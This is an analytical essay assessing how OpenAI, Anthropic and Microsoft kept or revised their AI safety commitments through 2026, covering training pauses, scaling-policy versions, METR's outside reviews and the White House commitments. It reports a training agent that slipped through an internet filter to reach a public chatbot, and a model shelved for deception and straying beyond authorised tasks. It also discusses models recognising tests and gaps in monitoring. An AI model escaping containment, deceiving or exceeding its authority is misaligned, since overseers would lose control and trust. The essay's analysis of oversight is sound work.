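OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence of its priorities than its wording, because some of that conduct delayed its own work. In July it suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

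OpenAI paused a second time within a month of the restart. On 20 September an agent in training, meant to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic stop had failed. OpenAI ended that run, then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

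OpenAI explained the decision in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026): "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough, and the agent had shown that this assumption was false. Stopping when a stated assumption fails is close to the public standard Altman had wanted, but OpenAI was still the only judge of when the argument had been repaired.

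OpenAI tightened its rules again in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, and a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

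The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. For suspicious behaviour that needed human judgement, OpenAI's targets in August allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert and up to 30 more for staff to rule out a false alarm. The agents in the Hugging Face attack carried out about 17,000 actions over a weekend. At that pace, they could have carried out a few hundred in that hour.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety tests can change what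 the company does, because the model was nearly finished and rivals were selling theirs.

Eleven days after that report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

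An outsider cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed. A company that holds dangerous hacking tools needs rules about sensitive information, and its safety staff must follow them too. But the dismissals could weaken outside scrutiny whichever account is true. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the three said they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. If employees now think an awkward conversation with METR could get them fired, METR will learn less from the access OpenAI has promised it.

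### The promises one by one

The table covers OpenAI's 2023 statements, the older arrangements Altman cited to support them, and the Superalignment promise that followed. "Untestable" means that nothing has happened so far that could show a breach.

| Promise or constraint | Result by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say more about audits during 2023 | Kept | OpenAI published a statement in October and a framework in December |
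| Experiment with public input | Kept | It paid for ten projects, without agreeing to follow their results |
| Independent audits before release | Changed | Outsiders test some models, mostly on terms OpenAI sets |
| Public standards for stopping a training run | Changed | OpenAI wrote its own standards, revised them, and judges whether it meets them |
| Nonprofit able to override any for-profit interest | Changed | The mission comes first only in safety and security decisions, but attorneys general can now enforce specific conditions |
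| Cap on investors' returns | Dropped | OpenAI removed it in October 2025 |
| A fifth of its 2023 compute for Superalignment | Dropped | OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months |
| Stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI | Untestable | The clause is still in the Charter, but OpenAI decides whether it applies |
| Change deployment plans if the balance of harm shifts | Untestable | OpenAI has delayed and restricted models, but never said what shift would require it to |
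| Operate as if the risks are existential | Untestable | Altman named no act that would break the promise |

OpenAI dropped the two promises with the clearest numbers, the cap and the share of compute. It gave up the most through the pauses and the shelved model, which it had not specifically promised in 2023. Someone relying on the February essay would have expected OpenAI to keep the cap, with no particular reason to expect the pauses.

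## What Anthropic and Microsoft bound themselves to, and what they have done since

Core Views contains one promise that outsiders could check. Anthropic planned, "in the near future", to commit publicly to developing models past a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Microsoft made more promises in the Blueprint, most of them smaller.

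### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic carried out the first half of its plan within seven months by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic modeled the policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards that a model with those capabilities would need. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards, including better protection against theft and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic committed to testing its models at least every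 three months, and whenever their effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more operations) grew fourfold.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. This was much firmer than any promise in the February essay because it specified both an action and a trigger. But Anthropic did the testing itself and could rewrite the policy.

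The policy also had an exception, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

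### How the rules changed

A year into the policy, Anthropic reported where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of other tests, and its tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. Outsiders could understand these lapses because the rules were specific. Anthropic responded partly by making the rules more flexible, and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

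The list of versions kept by Anthropic (2026) and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) show how the policy developed.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels and promises a pause if safeguards lag |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold |
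| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for each level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause, adds safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
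| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research, requires Anthropic to disclose redactions |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, and the timing invites suspicion. Anthropic said the dangers ASL-3 addresses come mainly from many people misusing a model, so an employee who stole one would add little to them.

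The other change concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had already written the sabotage risk report it had promised for models like this, so it did not use the change to avoid that work. But once a model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic no longer had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

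### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed these words in Version 3.0, in February 2026.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It will encourage the industry-wide measures but does not promise to take them alone. One of them is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which Anthropic had previously committed to. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did less, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen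 them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

In return, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it calls public but not binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in them it must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such a trial ends.

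The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but the US government had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

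Only the first reason is an objection to thresholds themselves, and it could have justified replacing them with more cautious ones. The other two concern the disadvantages of acting alone. Anthropic could have accepted those disadvantages and kept the promise by stopping when it reached a standard it could not meet.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic broke its promise. He accepts that the company might be right not to pause, and would rather it changed its policy openly than breached it silently. But he argues that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later.

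His best evidence is what Anthropic's staff said. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the clause. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, conceded that in 2023 and 2024 he and others had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and called this poor judgement.

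In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed revisions, and nobody has shown that it required a pause that Anthropic refused to make. Anthropic changed the rule before it became binding. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke the policy, but not to people who took a job or withheld criticism because employees had told them the rule would hold. Mowshowitz also notes that public anger was the means of enforcing the promise, since a voluntary promise has little else to support it.

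Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is a version of its case for building frontier models. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it. If four companies already offer such a model, a fifth does little to reduce the risk by withdrawing its own.

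The argument against pausing alone is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company stops, which is a large improvement for a single decision. Anthropic could reply that the other four would become more dangerous without its research and example. If their individual risks rose from 2% to 2.5%, the total would return to 9.6%, cancelling the benefit of the pause. The argument therefore requires Anthropic to have a considerable effect on its rivals' safety, which outsiders can't measure.

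Williams and Freund say Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which is the option they prefer. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have been burdensome.

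They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that halts its own work sends a far stronger warning than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to sound the alarm if it was in a pessimistic scenario, and a costly pause would have been the most convincing way to do that. Williams and Freund also thought that a company which blames a lack of collective action should press harder for regulation. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it proposed an agency that could stop releases.

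### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two cases. The first is that it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions.

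Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. Commercial pressure would be greatest in such a race, which in 2026 was a more realistic prospect than a secure lead or caution by every competitor.

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which has proved hard to define. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow about 81-fold in a year.

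Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The second comparison makes the test much harder to meet. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut growth from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace of progress, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that a steady overall pace is not a sign that progress is about to accelerate out of control. But a company in that position would depend heavily on AI to build the next AI systems, and this could happen without triggering the strictest rules in its policy.

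Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks. That is too short to count as extended, but it is some evidence that the company will slow down when no rule requires it.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic has done more to fulfil the second half of its 2023 plan, which was evaluation by outsiders. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on access to redacted and unredacted drafts, examined the claim that two Claude models posed a very low sabotage risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated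 its review to cover them.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser faults. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. According to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

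In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

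The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published report would therefore have reassured readers too much, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the full text. Still, the review was limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

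Anthropic gave up the veto that month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the employee-like access Amodei had promised in September. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can still remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and the design of its models, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

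The first results came out on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public therefore could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

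Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is socially too close to the companies. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR criticised Anthropic's methods in public while Anthropic still held a veto, so the closeness has not made it uncritical.

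Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with complete access and independence would therefore have to rely largely on judgement.

Outside review is also still mostly voluntary. The RSP requires it only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for it. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. It has sought much more review than its rules require, and more than it planned in 2023.

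The risk reports have also revealed failures that would otherwise have remained private. The August report disclosed that a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Classifiers are part of the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do, so this is a failure in one of its firmest commitments. The report also described several mistakes in training and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be worth much, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he said he had been wrong.

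### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Critics often cite a second reversal. In Core Views, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities.

This statement covers publishing and demonstrating capabilities, and it leaves Anthropic free to build the best model in the world. Anthropic broke no promise in Core Views when it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as better than GPT-4 on standard tests.

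Employees apparently went further in private. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, as a reason to worry less about the company. Mowshowitz had the same impression, and argues that Anthropic must have known people were making career decisions based on it and should have corrected them. Thomas thought this talk had influenced recruitment significantly more than the RSP. Habryka concedes that most of the evidence is private, so outsiders can't establish exactly what anyone promised.

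The reluctance has largely gone. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's call for a slower pace, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei admitted some mistakes, apparently including that comment, but stood by the strategy of influencing rivals from the frontier. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying the release of Claude Mythos and supporting California's SB 53.

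Anthropic still follows the written part of the policy by withholding research that might speed up other developers. But it redacted METR's evidence out of the same concern. In 2023, keeping capabilities secret seemed compatible with being open to outside evaluators. The two are harder to reconcile now that the main danger under review is AI that improves AI, because the information evaluators most need is also what competitors would most want.

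### Microsoft's promises

The largest ideas in the Blueprint, such as licences and safety brakes, needed governments to act, but Microsoft also made some promises that it could keep mostly on its own.

| Promise in the Blueprint | What happened | How well outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report every year | Reports appeared in May 2024 and June 2025 | Easily |
| Implement the NIST risk framework, with work over the summer of 2023 | Microsoft adopted the framework's structure | Partly, because the framework has no pass mark |
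| Have independent red teams test high-risk systems | Microsoft has tested many systems | Partly, because there is no public list of high-risk systems |
| Support a public registry of high-risk systems | The United States has no such registry | Poorly, because "support" requires no particular act |
| Support licensing of highly capable models | Smith argued for it in 2023 but not at the Senate hearing in 2025 | Poorly, for the same reason |

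Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* a little less than a year after the Blueprint. It described 30 responsible AI tools that Microsoft released in 2023. The second report followed slightly more than a year later. Anyone can confirm that the reports exist, but Microsoft chooses what to put in them, and the promise did not require it to disclose failures. Anthropic's risk reports include more information that is embarrassing to the company.

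The NIST framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Microsoft organised its first transparency report around them and had already aligned its internal rules closely with the framework, so it has very probably kept this promise. But the framework is voluntary guidance that each organisation adapts to its needs, so two companies could both implement it and accept very different risks. In 2025 Microsoft obtained certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification is stronger evidence because an outside auditor has to agree, but it covers the company's procedures and not the safety of its models.

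Microsoft used "independent" to mean that the red team's testers had not built the system, so they could still be Microsoft employees. In January 2025, its AI red team reported testing more than 100 generative AI products. But confirming that Microsoft kept the promise would require knowing how many of its systems were high-risk and whether the team tested all of them. The public registry that Microsoft supported would have provided some of this information.

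Microsoft's testing of Bing in India shows why outside checks matter. Part 2 of the Blueprint presents the new Bing as an example of careful development, but in June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with GPT-4 on users in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later. The tests came before the Blueprint, so they did not break its promises, but its readers could not have known about them.

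Smith's public support for licensing had faded by 2025. Microsoft had not said how long it would support licensing or what it would do to show that support, so it could stop without clearly breaking a promise.

The narrow promises were easier to verify and cheaper to keep. An annual report costs a company of Microsoft's size almost nothing, whereas a licensing law could have delayed its most valuable products. So a good record on checkable promises is weak evidence of how a company would behave if safety became expensive.

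### A promise to pause from Microsoft

Microsoft made a more demanding promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Microsoft and 15 other companies had agreed to publish policies on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, and Microsoft met that deadline.

The framework covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy. Microsoft first looks for models that might be dangerous by testing general abilities such as reasoning, planning and tool use. Specialists then examine those models more closely and rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft must reduce the danger to medium or low before it deploys the model. It also promises that if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, it will pause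 development and deployment until it can.

This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped a year later. It restricted Microsoft much less, because Microsoft was then getting its most capable models from OpenAI and training mostly smaller ones itself. The promise began to matter more in October 2025, when a new agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own. As with the early RSP, the company judges its own models, and nobody will learn how firmly Microsoft will keep the promise until a pause would hurt the company.

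### The White House commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all signed one identical set of promises. On 21 July 2023 they and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to:

- test models with internal and external experts before release;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect the parameters of unreleased models;
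- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- do research on risks to society; and
- build AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

Nine more companies signed over the following year. The text set no deadlines and no penalties.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani assessed all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into specific indicators and credited a company with each one that its publicly disclosed conduct satisfied. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, ahead of both Anthropic and Microsoft. The average was only a little over half.

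The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. Anthropic and Microsoft both emphasised the danger of theft, but this is also where a company has the best excuse for saying nothing, since describing its defences in detail could help an attacker.

The study's main limitation is that it scores only what companies disclose. A company that protects its models well but says nothing scores zero, below one that describes mediocre protection. The commitments were also so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. They could not tell which practices a company had adopted because of its promise and which it would have adopted anyway.

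The scores therefore measure how much of its compliance each company makes public. OpenAI ranked first, but its score did not predict the Hugging Face attack. Wang and her colleagues recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their public commitments. For security commitments, an outside auditor could inspect a company's defences and publish only the verdict, so that the evidence doesn't help thieves.
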